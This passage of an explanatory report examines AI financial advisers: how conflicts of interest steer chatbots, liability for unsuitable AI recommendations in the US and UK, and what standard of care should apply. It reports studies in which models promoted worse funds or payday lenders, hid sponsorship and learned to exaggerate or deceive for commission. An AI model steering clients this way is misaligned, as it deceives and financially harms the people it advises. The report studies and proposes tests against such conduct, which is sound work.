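Training can have a similar effect without anyone writing an instruction. If a developer rewards a model when customers buy something or keep chatting, the model may learn to exaggerate. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes a model that began to mention "high-quality materials" after it was trained to sell non-financial products. The original model had made no claim about materials. The phrase was not clearly false, but it could mislead buyers.

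Finally, a fund manager might pay for a prominent place in the answer or a referral fee for each client who signs up. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that by May 2026, ads could appear below ChatGPT's answers for some users and within Google's AI Overviews in some countries, while Anthropic had an explicit no-ads position. The platforms said their ads were clearly labelled, and labelled ads are easier to notice than a paid preference inside the answer. Choukhmane's co-author de Silva told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that because so many people ask models about money, "there may be an incentive to get people to buy certain products".

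An assistant may also rely on a website that earns commission from the products it reviews, even if the assistant's developer receives nothing. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes that platforms label answers based on such sources, using signals like the tracking codes in affiliate links to identify the sources.

If a brokerage runs the AI adviser, Regulation Best Interest treats these arrangements as conflicts of interest:

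| Route | What the conflict obligation requires | Could the client detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to favour a product | Disclose or eliminate the conflict | Rarely, because she cannot see the instruction |
| Restricted product list | Disclose the limits and related conflicts, and prevent them from putting the firm's interest first | Yes, if she reads the disclosure or looks up other products |
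| Training for sales or engagement | Disclose or eliminate the conflict | Almost never from her own conversation |
| Paid placement or referral fee | Disclose or eliminate the conflict | Only if the firm labels or discloses the payment |

The extra duty to mitigate conflicts covers only incentives for individual brokers, and a chatbot is not a "natural person" and receives no bonus. If the bank replaces its commissioned brokers with a chatbot instructed to sell the same fund, it may only have to disclose the conflict, not mitigate it. The care obligation would still forbid the bank to put its own interest first, but the conflict obligation would protect the client only as far as disclosure works.

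### What happens when a chatbot promotes the worse fund

In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, participants faced a choice very like the one between the bank's two funds. Each participant decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, and then picked one of two funds tracking the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and 3 percent. For someone investing *x* units each time, what remains after fees is proportional to:

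- Fund A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91
- Fund B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97

Investing 45 units leaves 39.1 in fund A or 37.8 in fund B. Investing 100 units leaves 89.2 in A or 91.2 in B. However the market performs, A is better below about 67 units and B is better above that, so the researchers could identify a bad choice without knowing anyone's risk tolerance.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. It had information on the fees and the amount invested, and instructions to promote one randomly chosen fund. Other participants received advice from people who would earn a bonus if the investor picked a particular fund.

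| Adviser | Picked the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Picked the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 percent picked the better fund, so the chatbot could help as well as harm. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini neutrally which fund was better in 1,000 cases, it was right 99 percent of the time, so ignorance does not explain why it promoted the worse fund. A model could therefore pass even a perfect test of product knowledge and still mislead clients because its firm told it to.

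Financial literacy gave limited protection. Participants who invested at least 67 units tended to be more financially literate, and 87.7 percent of them chose correctly on their own. That share fell to 48.4 percent when the chatbot presented as neutral promoted the worse fund.

Disclosing the bank's interest made no measurable difference. However, participants learned only that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice, not how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. Telling the client that the bank earns $350 a year more from its own fund might work better, but the experiment did not test this. The professional advisers were almost as persuasive as the chatbot when promoting the worse fund. With only 200 investors in that group, the small gap could be due to chance.

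*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a smaller trial with 233 people, also covered financial choices and found that AI systems with hidden objectives moved people's preferences towards harmful options. Giving the systems established psychological tactics did not increase the harm, so a firm may be able to cause it just by giving a model the wrong goal.

### Do models follow a sponsor's hint?

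GPT-5 mini had a clear order to promote one fund. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would favour a sponsor after a softer suggestion. In their financial test, the system prompt asked the model to promote payday lenders (which make short-term loans at very high cost), but only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A user in serious financial trouble then asked for advice.

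In this test, Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders at most 1 percent of the time, while every other model did so more than 60 percent of the time, even though the prompt included a reason not to.

There is little comparable evidence on how often models favour a sponsor's investments without a direct order. Wu and colleagues' larger test was about flights rather than financial products. Models acting as a travel site's assistant had to choose between a cheap flight and a similar sponsored one that cost about twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers recorded whether models that brought up a sponsored alternative disclosed the sponsorship.

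| Model | Suggested the payday lenders | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 50% | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Over 60% | 83% | About 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Over 60% | 37% | About 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0–1% | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus was the best of these models at protecting users from the lenders and the worst at disclosing sponsorship, so a firm cannot assume that a model that does well on one will do well on the other. The researchers found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops, so a reviewer who checked only the facts would have missed the steering.

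Newer models have replaced all four, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but other models have shown the same behaviour. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI ones. They counted payday-loan promotions in all 200 of the OpenAI trials and in 958 of 1,000 trials with the others. They searched for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also count a warning against such loans. After reading 30 answers, they estimated that this inflated the figures by less than 2 percent. A sample that small cannot rule out an error several times that size, but even then the rates would be very high.

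Labels may do little to help clients resist a chatbot's sales pitch. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book, again not a financial product, from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent chose one. The share was 26.8 percent, not significantly higher, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. It rose to 61.2 percent when the chatbot tried to persuade people. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered it only to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

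Books are a matter of taste, so a sponsored choice was not necessarily a bad one. Still, the comparison suggests that a chatbot that argues for the sponsor is more of a concern than a prominent ad. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7 percent still chose a sponsored book, and fewer than 15 percent of those participants reported noticing any bias.

### The changed-commission test

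A tester can detect steering by giving an AI adviser the same client and products twice and changing only the commission. For the bank, a tester could write 300 client profiles and run each one with the commission on the first fund, then on the second. The order of the funds, their fees and the client's words would stay the same.

Suppose the chatbot switches to the better-paying fund for 24 clients, switches away from it for 6 and makes the same choice for the other 270. The commission has then raised the share of recommendations for the better-paying fund by (24 − 6)/300, or 6 percentage points. If the commission had no effect, the 30 switches should split roughly evenly, and the chance of at least 24 being to the better-paying fund would be below one in 1,000. The tester should also rerun some profiles unchanged to see how much the answers vary anyway.

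In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) built a similar test for travel packages. The same simulated traveller considered the same package twice, once after a sales message from a model that had been told the commission and once after a plain factual description. The sales message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points across 143 cases when one model played the traveller, and by 3.5 points when another did. Liu chose travellers who were close to undecided, so ordinary customers might be swayed less. The messages also differed in style, so some of the effect may come from livelier writing. Changing only the commission in the bank's test would avoid that problem.

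The test should include a version with no commission on either fund. Wu and colleagues varied the flight commission between 1, 10 and 20 percent and modelled the odds of a sponsored recommendation as

log-odds = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price)/customer's wealth + γ × commission earned

Here, α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to what the customer loses, and γ is its sensitivity to what the company gains. Many models strongly favoured the sponsor in general but reacted inconsistently to the size of the commission. A tester who only compared a 10 percent commission with a 20 percent one might find no difference, even if the chatbot favoured the sponsor at both rates.

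The explanation can also change even when the recommendation doesn't, so the tester should check whether the chatbot leaves out the higher fee or praises the better-paying fund more warmly. Testing whether clients follow the advice requires a separate experiment with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) has a useful design for this, with a comparison group that reads cards arguing for one of two invented funds instead of talking to a model. This helps separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of reading arguments for a fund.

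Changing the commission reveals its influence only if the chatbot uses the commission when giving advice. If the bank has left the cheaper fund off the list, the chatbot cannot recommend it at any commission, so the tester has to add the fund and see whether the advice changes. If training has taught the model to prefer the bank's products, the commission may not appear in its data, so the tester would need to compare its advice with an earlier version's advice for the same clients.

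Clients cannot run these tests, but they can ask for a comparison. When Maier and colleagues had users request a neutral table before the recommendation, picks of sponsored flights fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent for the open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero for the OpenAI models. A table of fees would probably help the bank's client too, if it included the cheaper fund.

### Are an AI's incentives easier to remove?

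Defenders of AI advisers can argue that a firm can inspect and remove a chatbot's incentives more easily than a salesperson's. Nobody can rerun a broker's conversation with a different commission, and cancelling the commission may not change the broker's mind. Greubel and colleagues cite research showing that human advisers sometimes invest their own money in the costly products they recommend. In their experiment, the model promoted the worse fund when instructed to, but identified the better one almost perfectly once the instruction was removed.

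This argument is strong when the incentive is a line in the system prompt, provided the firm deletes the line. Leaving it in and adding an instruction to put the client first is less reliable. When Wu and colleagues did this, many models improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in almost every case, frequently over 90 percent of the time.

An incentive learned in training is harder to find than a written instruction because there is no line of text to locate and delete. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, made some progress on this problem with four small models. In one setting, the model was an investment adviser on commission, and the product that paid it most had the lowest expected return and the highest volatility. Nobody told the models to deceive. The researchers found small groups of attention heads, the components that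 control which earlier text a model draws on, and altered them while the model was reasoning. This reduced deception even in settings they had not used to find the heads. They deliberately collected equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, so the study does not show how often such an adviser would deceive clients.

A brokerage that rents a model over the internet usually cannot alter the model's components in this way. To support a claim that its chatbot has no incentive to sell, it would have to show an inspector the full system prompt, the rules for choosing and ranking products, and every payment linked to a recommendation. It would also have to keep these records for each version and repeat the changed-commission test after updates. Herweg, in the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), likewise calls for monitoring and auditing, and says transparency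 about the use of AI is not enough. The brokerage could produce most of this evidence itself, but only the developer could say what the model's training had rewarded.

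## Who is answerable when an AI's recommendation is unsuitable?

Suppose a 74-year-old retiree with 400,000 dollars or pounds in savings asks an AI system how to get a steady income and mentions that she may soon need to pay for care. The system recommends a fund that owns office buildings, and she invests 300,000. When property prices fall, the fund suspends withdrawals. She needs the money for a care home, so she sells her stake to a specialist buyer for 180,000, a loss of 120,000.

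The recommendation was clearly unsuitable, but her chances of getting the 120,000 back depend largely on who supplied the AI.

| Route | Authorised firm, using its own or a vendor's AI | Maker of a general-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| US: regulators | SEC and FINRA, for a broker | Mainly consumer protection authorities |
| US: arbitration | FINRA, if she asks for it | Whatever the terms of service provide |
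| US: legal claims | Claims under state law, but none under Reg BI itself | Negligence, misrepresentation or consumer protection claims |
| UK: Financial Ombudsman Service | Yes | No |
| UK: compensation scheme | Yes, if the firm has failed | No |
| UK: Senior Managers Regime | Yes | No |
| UK: legal claims | Breach of the FCA's suitability rules, or negligence | Negligence, misrepresentation or consumer law |

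### If an American broker supplied the AI

If the chatbot belonged to her brokerage, the SEC or FINRA could punish the firm under Reg BI, but that might do little for her. Regulators choose their own cases, and the sum Western had to pay was tiny compared with its L Bond sales.

As the National Law Review explains, Reg BI creates no private right of action, so a client cannot sue for a breach of the rule alone. When the SEC proposed the rule, it said it did not intend to create such a right, and many commenters asked it to make this explicit.

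State law fills the gap unevenly. Massachusetts has a stricter fiduciary rule for brokers, which its highest court upheld against a challenge from the trading app Robinhood. According to the National Law Review, the court treated Reg BI as a minimum standard that states may exceed. By contrast, in *Anderson v. Edward D. Jones & Co* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that a broker advising clients on which type of account to hold owed them no fiduciary duty under FINRA's suitability rule, the Advisers Act or California law. The California cases the clients relied on applied only where the professional had a high degree of control over the account.

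The decision is not a precedent, and the advice predated Reg BI. But the point about control could matter for software. An agent that chose the property fund and bought it without asking her would have much more control than a chatbot that only suggested it.

Negligence claims can also fail because some states do not allow them when the duty comes only from a contract. Jones Day (2026), which defended the brokerage NewEdge, reports that a judge dismissed a negligence claim on this basis under Pennsylvania law, and Orrick (2026) describes a similar ruling under Minnesota law. Both cases were about the interest brokerages paid on clients' uninvested cash. A claim over a careless recommendation might avoid this problem, because the duty to advise carefully can arise outside the contract.

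Arbitration is probably her best option. FINRA Rule 12200 requires a brokerage to arbitrate a dispute about its business if the customer asks, and most brokerage agreements require customers to arbitrate too. A firm that ignores an award may be breaking FINRA's conduct rules, according to the *12000. Code of Arbitration Procedure for Customer Disputes*. Arbitrators can also treat a breach of Reg BI as evidence that the firm was careless.

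Her case may be easier to prove because she dealt with a chatbot. A dispute with a human broker often depends on what each side remembers of a phone call, but here the brokerage should have a transcript in which she mentions paying for care.

However, FINRA arbitrators usually give no reasons for an award unless both sides request them. She could therefore recover the full $120,000 without other firms learning how well their chatbots must understand an illiquid fund. If the brokerage had gone bankrupt, she might recover very little. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces cash and securities missing from customers' accounts at a failed brokerage, but it does not compensate them for bad advice.

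### If the broker rented the model

An investor who gets an unsuitable recommendation from a brokerage's AI has much the same claim against the brokerage whether it built the model or rented it from a vendor. She has no contract with the vendor and may never have heard of it. If the brokerage could transfer its duty to the vendor, she would have to pursue a company with no licence to lose. She also could not force the vendor into FINRA arbitration, because Rule 12200 covers only FINRA members and people associated with them. The duty therefore stays with the brokerage, as it would in Britain.

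After paying the client, the brokerage may still be able to claim the money from the vendor under their contract. But AI developers' standard business terms typically make the customer responsible for checking outputs and cap the developer's liability at about a year's fees. Suppose the brokerage pays $60,000 a year for the model, and the model recommends the fund to 50 clients who each lose $120,000. The brokerage could owe them $6 million and recover at most about $60,000 from the vendor.

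The brokerage also needs information from the vendor to show that it took reasonable care. It would want to know how recent the model's training data are, how the model performed in tests on similar products, and whether the model was rewarded for sales during training. It would also need advance notice of changes to the model or the right to stay on a fixed version, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct the client's conversation. Vendors seldom promise all of this in their standard terms, and developers tend to keep the details of training secret.

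The brokerage's own tests can make up for some of this, but only until the vendor changes the model. A firm that can get neither a fixed version nor notice of changes probably should not let the model recommend investments to clients.

Responsibility is harder to trace if the client never visits the brokerage's website. Mills notes that some financial firms have integrated their apps into ChatGPT, so a customer may not know whether the firm, the model's developer or someone else is responsible for what she reads. If ChatGPT took the fund's details from the brokerage's app and added the recommendation itself, the brokerage and the developer could blame each other, and it might be that neither had the whole record.

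### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decided

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot said that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even after flying. The chatbot linked to a page saying that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

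Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

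The decision against Air Canada has little legal weight. The tribunal handles small claims, Air Canada did not produce the contract terms it relied on, and nobody explained how the chatbot worked. Hedley (2024), writing for fellow legal scholars in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it an incremental development of the law on automated tools. Still, it is hard to dispute that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, and a brokerage that blamed its chatbot for a wrong answer would probably lose too.

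If the chatbot told the retired client that she could withdraw from the fund at any time, her case closely resembles Moffatt's, and the same reasoning helps her. If it described the limits on withdrawals accurately and recommended the fund anyway, she has no false statement to point to. Her complaint is then that the fund was wrong for someone who would soon need the money, which suitability rules are written to address and the law of misrepresentation mostly is not.

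### If a British firm supplied the AI

In the UK, the client would first complain to the firm. If it rejected her complaint or took longer than eight weeks, she could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and its decision binds the firm if she accepts it. Its maximum award is well above £120,000. She could instead sue the firm for breaching the FCA's suitability rules, a kind of claim that American clients cannot bring under Reg BI. The FCA excluded breaches of the Consumer Duty from this right to sue.

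If the firm has failed and cannot pay, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, funded by an industry levy, may compensate her. In 2025 its limit for investment advice was £85,000 per person for each failed firm. Even the full amount would leave her £35,000 short, but an American client with a bankrupt broker could easily recover less.

The Senior Managers Regime gives a named person a reason to prevent the client's loss, though it does not compensate the client. Each senior manager has a formal statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the part of the business it covers. If the manager responsible for the chatbot launched it without testing it on clients who would soon need cash, the FCA could fine or ban that manager. A manager who had tested it, monitored real conversations and acted on the errors would have a good defence even though the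 client lost money.

Mills found that the regime works well when AI recommends and a person decides. It is harder to apply when a person only approves or observes what the AI does, because the manager may struggle to show meaningful control over an opaque system that changes over time. No firm that responded to the review wanted to change who is accountable, but respondents asked for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. The AI itself cannot be held answerable, because the Law Commission has confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be sued or prosecuted.

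Under the FCA's current view of the regulatory perimeter, none of the three protections applies if a general-purpose assistant made the recommendation. In the survey for the Mills Review, 67 percent of respondents were concerned about a lack of protection if AI in financial services went wrong.

If a court disagreed with the FCA and found that the assistant had given regulated advice without authorisation, the consequences could reach beyond its developer. Under section 27 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a client who invested with an authorised firm because of an unauthorised adviser can sometimes cancel the investment and get her money back from the firm. In *Adams v Options* (2021), the Court of Appeal let a man recover his money from a pension provider after an unauthorised introducer had advised him. When deciding whether to refuse this remedy, a court must consider whether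 the firm knew about the unauthorised activity. An investment platform that did not know its customer had consulted ChatGPT would therefore have a much better defence than the pension provider had.

### If a general-purpose assistant gave the advice

PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) contrasts the formal redress available to a licensed adviser's client with what a chatbot's user has: "When an AI model gives bad advice, the client has the advice." This is slightly too bleak, because the user can still bring an ordinary legal claim, but each kind of claim faces a serious obstacle.

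The first obstacle to recovering a loss is the contract. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers provided the service "as is" and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months. For a customer paying $20 a month, the limit is $240. If an American court decided that the company was an unregistered investment adviser, the customer might be able to cancel the contract under the Advisers Act. But the Supreme Court held in 1979 that this remedy returns what a client paid the adviser, not investment losses, so the customer might again receive about $240.

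Negligence law also limits claims for purely financial losses. In the United States, a claim for negligent misrepresentation generally requires false information and justifiable reliance, and a developer would cite its warnings that the assistant can make mistakes to argue that the reliance was not justified. In the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that someone who carelessly gives wrong information can be liable for another person's financial loss, but the bank won because it had given its reference "without responsibility". Courts can now disregard unfair disclaimers, so a British user's claim would not necessarily fail.

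The European Union's new product liability directive does not fill this gap. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software and AI, without proof of negligence, and it applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. But it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, and its recitals exclude pure economic loss. If a defective AI system led the client to buy the property fund, she would have to rely on national law. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make negligence easier to prove in cases involving AI, but said in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

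Public authorities have more ways to act. In October 2026 several US states sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (2026). A state could use similar laws against a developer that exaggerated how well its assistant advises investors, although those suits are not about investments. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies that mislead consumers, and Mills wants the FCA to seek the same direct powers.

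### Has anyone sued over an AI's investment advice?

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a lawsuit, arbitration award or judgment from 2025 or 2026 in which a client sought compensation for a chatbot's unsuitable investment recommendation. Such cases may exist, since clients can settle privately and a short arbitration award need not mention the software. Regulators have continued to pursue robo-advisers. *Robo-Advisor Lawsuits*, an advertisement for the Lyon Firm, a law firm that represents investors, says the SEC issued an order against Ally Invest Advisors in March 2026 over a conflict of interest that Ally had not disclosed for nearly six years.

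The closest private case is about legal advice. The Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that a California business owner sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal guidance, and that he relied on defective confidentiality agreements. His claim also involves reliance on professional-style advice, so a ruling on it could show how a court would treat the property fund.

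Another suit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. An investor could similarly argue that a developer had given investment advice without registering. But the medical case involves physical harm, which courts compensate more readily than financial loss.

Losses may be much more common than lawsuits. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in which 19 percent said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The true figure may be far lower. Pearl.com, the company behind the survey, sells access to human professionals and so benefits from distrust of chatbots, and some respondents may have blamed a chatbot for an ordinary fall in the market. Few people would hire a lawyer over a loss of a few hundred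 dollars, but a British customer of an authorised firm could take a loss that small to the ombudsman for free.

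## Should the standard be the same, lighter or stricter than for people?

The standard of care determines how much the provider of an AI adviser must do to prevent losses, while compensation helps only after they occur. There are serious arguments for holding AI advisers to the same standard as people, a lighter one or a stricter one, and for creating a separate regime for them.

The choice of standard affects clients differently. Suppose a 24-year-old beginner has 5,000, in dollars or pounds, in an account that pays 1 percent. She wants to invest it for the long term, and a cheap fund that tracks the world's stock markets would probably suit her. Suppose also that a 71-year-old retiree has 250,000 in savings that earn 4 percent. He is thinking of putting 100,000 into a five-year structured note that his bank has offered him, which pays 7 percent a year. Like the brokerage's note, this one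 has a barrier at 60 percent of a stock index's starting level, so he would lose half his investment if the index halved.

### Equal duties for the same work

Suitability rules exist because clients can rarely check the advice they get. A beginner who asks a chatbot which fund to buy relies on the answer much as she would rely on a broker's, and a bad answer costs her just as much. If the reason for the rules applies to both chatbots and brokers, both should be held to the same duty.

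CFA Institute, which runs the CFA exams, takes roughly this view. According to BriefGlance's *CFA Institute Urges Functional AI Oversight to Protect UK Retail Investors* (2026), the institute told the Mills Review that oversight should depend on what an AI system does, not on its label, and should stay within Britain's existing framework.

The FCA accepts the argument for authorised firms but does not apply it to general-purpose assistants. In November it reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. Mills defines "advice-like support" as highly personalised help from AI models that would count as regulated advice if the regulatory perimeter covered it. By that definition, an assistant's answer can be the same in substance as an authorised firm's without carrying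 the firm's duty.

Fair competition is the other argument for equal duties. Regulated firms told Mills that the rules stop them from offering the personalised support that unregulated AI platforms already provide. General consumer law does not give users of those platforms equivalent protection. ShareSoc's *The Mills Review*, an article from a group that represents individual shareholders, notes that the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has no equivalent of the Consumer Duty and gives consumers no private right of redress for economic loss.

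The same rule can affect a broker and a general-purpose assistant very differently. Caspi and colleagues doubted that anyone could establish whether a language model had a reasonable basis for a recommendation or had properly considered the client's information. They discussed banning chatbots that could not comply with the existing rules, but thought a ban would be hard to enforce because the models are so complex that it is almost impossible to prove whether they comply. Holding assistants to the same duties as brokers might therefore amount to a ban that regulators could not enforce.

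This objection has weakened since it was made. A regulator can test whether a model gives the same advice to two clients who differ in a decisive fact, without tracing the model's parameters. The objection also applies to human brokers, since nobody can trace their neurons.

An older dispute about robo-advisers also supports equal duties. Critics argued that a robo-adviser could not meet the fiduciary duty of care because a preset questionnaire would miss things that a conversation would reveal. Other scholars replied that the duty's extent depends on the service the adviser and client agreed on. By that reasoning, a brokerage could offer an AI that only helps people start long-term investing, and owe full care within those limits. The AI would still have to ask the beginner about her debts and when she needs the money, because the recommendation depends on both, whatever the contract covers.

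A general-purpose assistant has no such agreed limits. The same chat might cover a tax return, a recipe and the retiree's note. Its developer could accept the duties and build a separate investing service, or stop the assistant from recommending investments. The case for equal duties is strong for brokers, but for assistants it depends on how much clients would lose if developers chose to stop these recommendations.

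### When the alternative is no advice

Supporters of lighter duties argue first that few people can get advice now. Mills says that only 9 percent of UK consumers use traditional financial advice and that £300 billion is sitting in low-interest accounts. Choukhmane and colleagues cite surveys in which around half of adults in the US and the UK report using language models for financial guidance, and suggest that this may already be more than the share who consult a human adviser.

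Cost is a large part of the reason. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites research on Canadian households whose advised portfolios cost about 2.5 percent a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle funds, which reduce risk as the investor ages. A 2.5 percent charge on the beginner's 5,000 is 125 a year. Few advisers could collect her details, research the products and keep the required records for that.

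The argument for a lighter standard is that if full duties make simple advice too expensive to offer, they protect people from bad advice mainly by leaving them with none, so regulators should require less where mistakes are less dangerous. Britain has already moved this way with targeted support, and many in the industry want AI to take it further. Investment Week's *FCA's AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reports that leaders of wealth and advice businesses particularly welcomed the parts of the Mills Review on using AI to lower the cost of advice or provide other forms of guidance. Mills suggests that the FCA could later let firms tailor targeted support more closely to individuals if AI becomes more capable and less prone to error.

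The disagreement is partly about what to compare AI advice with. Suppose the beginner also owes 5,000 on a credit card at 20 percent, and the AI recommends the index fund without asking about debts.

| What she does with the 5,000 | Expected benefit in a year |
|---|---|
| Leaves it in the account at 1 percent | 50 |
| Buys the fund, if it returns 5 percent | 250 |
| Pays off the card | 1,000 |

The AI has left her 200 better off than no advice would have, though at more risk, and 750 worse off than an adviser who asked one obvious question would have. Supporters of lighter duties can call this a success, while supporters of equal duties can call it a clear breach.

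Reading the 9 percent figure to mean that 91 percent of people need advice and cannot get it also overstates the problem. Some people manage their money well on their own, some have nothing to invest, and some would turn down free advice. A chatbot can also be worse than what it replaces. In the FCA's pilot, people given only a chatbot chose savings accounts less well than people given written guidance.

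Some respondents to the Mills Review were much less optimistic than the wealth managers. Consumer advisers and advocacy groups reported several cases of people already making poor financial decisions because AI gave them inaccurate or incomplete information. Other respondents feared a two-tier system, in which people with access to good AI tools do better than everyone else. Greg Davies of the behavioural finance company Oxford Risk said in International Adviser that giving everyone "a plausible-sounding chatbot" would not close the advice gap. His company would benefit if firms needed more sophisticated tools, but the FCA has seen similar problems. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, reports Jessica Rusu's complaint that some firms were building AI tools that met no defined need, excluded vulnerable customers or could do less than the firms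 claimed.

The cost argument has a further weakness as a case for favouring AI advisers. Feng and colleagues note that suitability tests and continuing reports raise costs for human advisers. But software can ask the beginner ten questions for a few pennies, so the duty to know the client is much cheaper for an AI adviser than for a person. It would be odd to relax the duty for the adviser that can meet it more easily. A lighter rule for AI alone would also reward a firm for replacing a careful human adviser with a careless chatbot.

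Varying the duties by product avoids this. A person or an AI could ask a short set of questions before recommending a cheap, diversified fund, but would owe full duties when recommending the note. British and EU rules already make a similar distinction for sales without advice. A broker can generally take a customer's order for an ordinary index fund without checking whether she understands it, but must first assess her knowledge and experience if the product is complex. The list of simple products would have to depend on how each one works, not on its name.

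Governments could also reduce the shortage without relaxing anyone's duties. Mills recommends that the FCA explore a free, public-interest AI service for financial information and guidance, possibly run with the Money and Pensions Service, a public body. It could help the beginner without earning more from one fund than another. The service does not exist yet, and Mills does not specify how it would be funded or designed.

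### One flaw, every client

The case for stricter duties is that one error in a model's account of the note can reach every client who asks about it. A firm can also question a model thousands of times before launch, which it could never do with a person. If the possible harm is greater and precautions are easier to take, the firm should take more of them.

Negligence law has a simple formula for this. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is careless if they omit a precaution when

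*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the loss without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Running 30,000 test questions through a leading model would cost about $17,000 at the prices Sugiura and colleagues paid for the Japanese exams. Suppose an adviser has a 2 percent chance of misreading the note, the test would catch the mistake, and each misled client would lose $1,000.

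| Adviser | Clients | Expected loss without the test | Is a $17,000 test worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human broker | 100 | 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000 | No |
| Firm's AI | 50,000 | 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million | Yes |

A requirement of "reasonable diligence" invites the same comparison as Hand's formula, although suitability rules do not use the formula itself. The comparison is between the burden of a precaution and the expected harm it would prevent. An AI adviser may therefore need far more testing than a person under the same legal standard. That extra testing is much of what supporters of stricter duties want, and a regulator could ask for it without a new rule.

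Some proposals go beyond the existing standard. Hong Kong's regulator, for example, expects a person to check every answer an AI gives, but does not expect a second person to check every answer from a human adviser. Feng and colleagues propose five principles for AI in financial planning. Two of them, fiduciary duty and personalisation that adapts to the client, largely restate what good human advisers already do. The other three (technical robustness, ethical and fairness constraints, and auditability) would require a firm to show that its system works under stress, treats groups of clients fairly and leaves a record that others can inspect. The principles are sensible, but they do not specify what error rate or amount of testing would be enough.

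If several firms use the same model, they may miss a shared flaw even when each is under strict duties. Mills warns that when a supplier's update changes a widely used model, each firm may see only signs of trouble too weak to prompt action, while the harm builds up across the market. He therefore recommends that the FCA monitor outcomes across firms. That would put part of the burden on the regulator, which can see the complaints from all of them.

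Human advisers can share mistakes too, as the Western brokers did. Software makes such mistakes faster and more uniformly, but a badly trained sales force can still mislead thousands of people.

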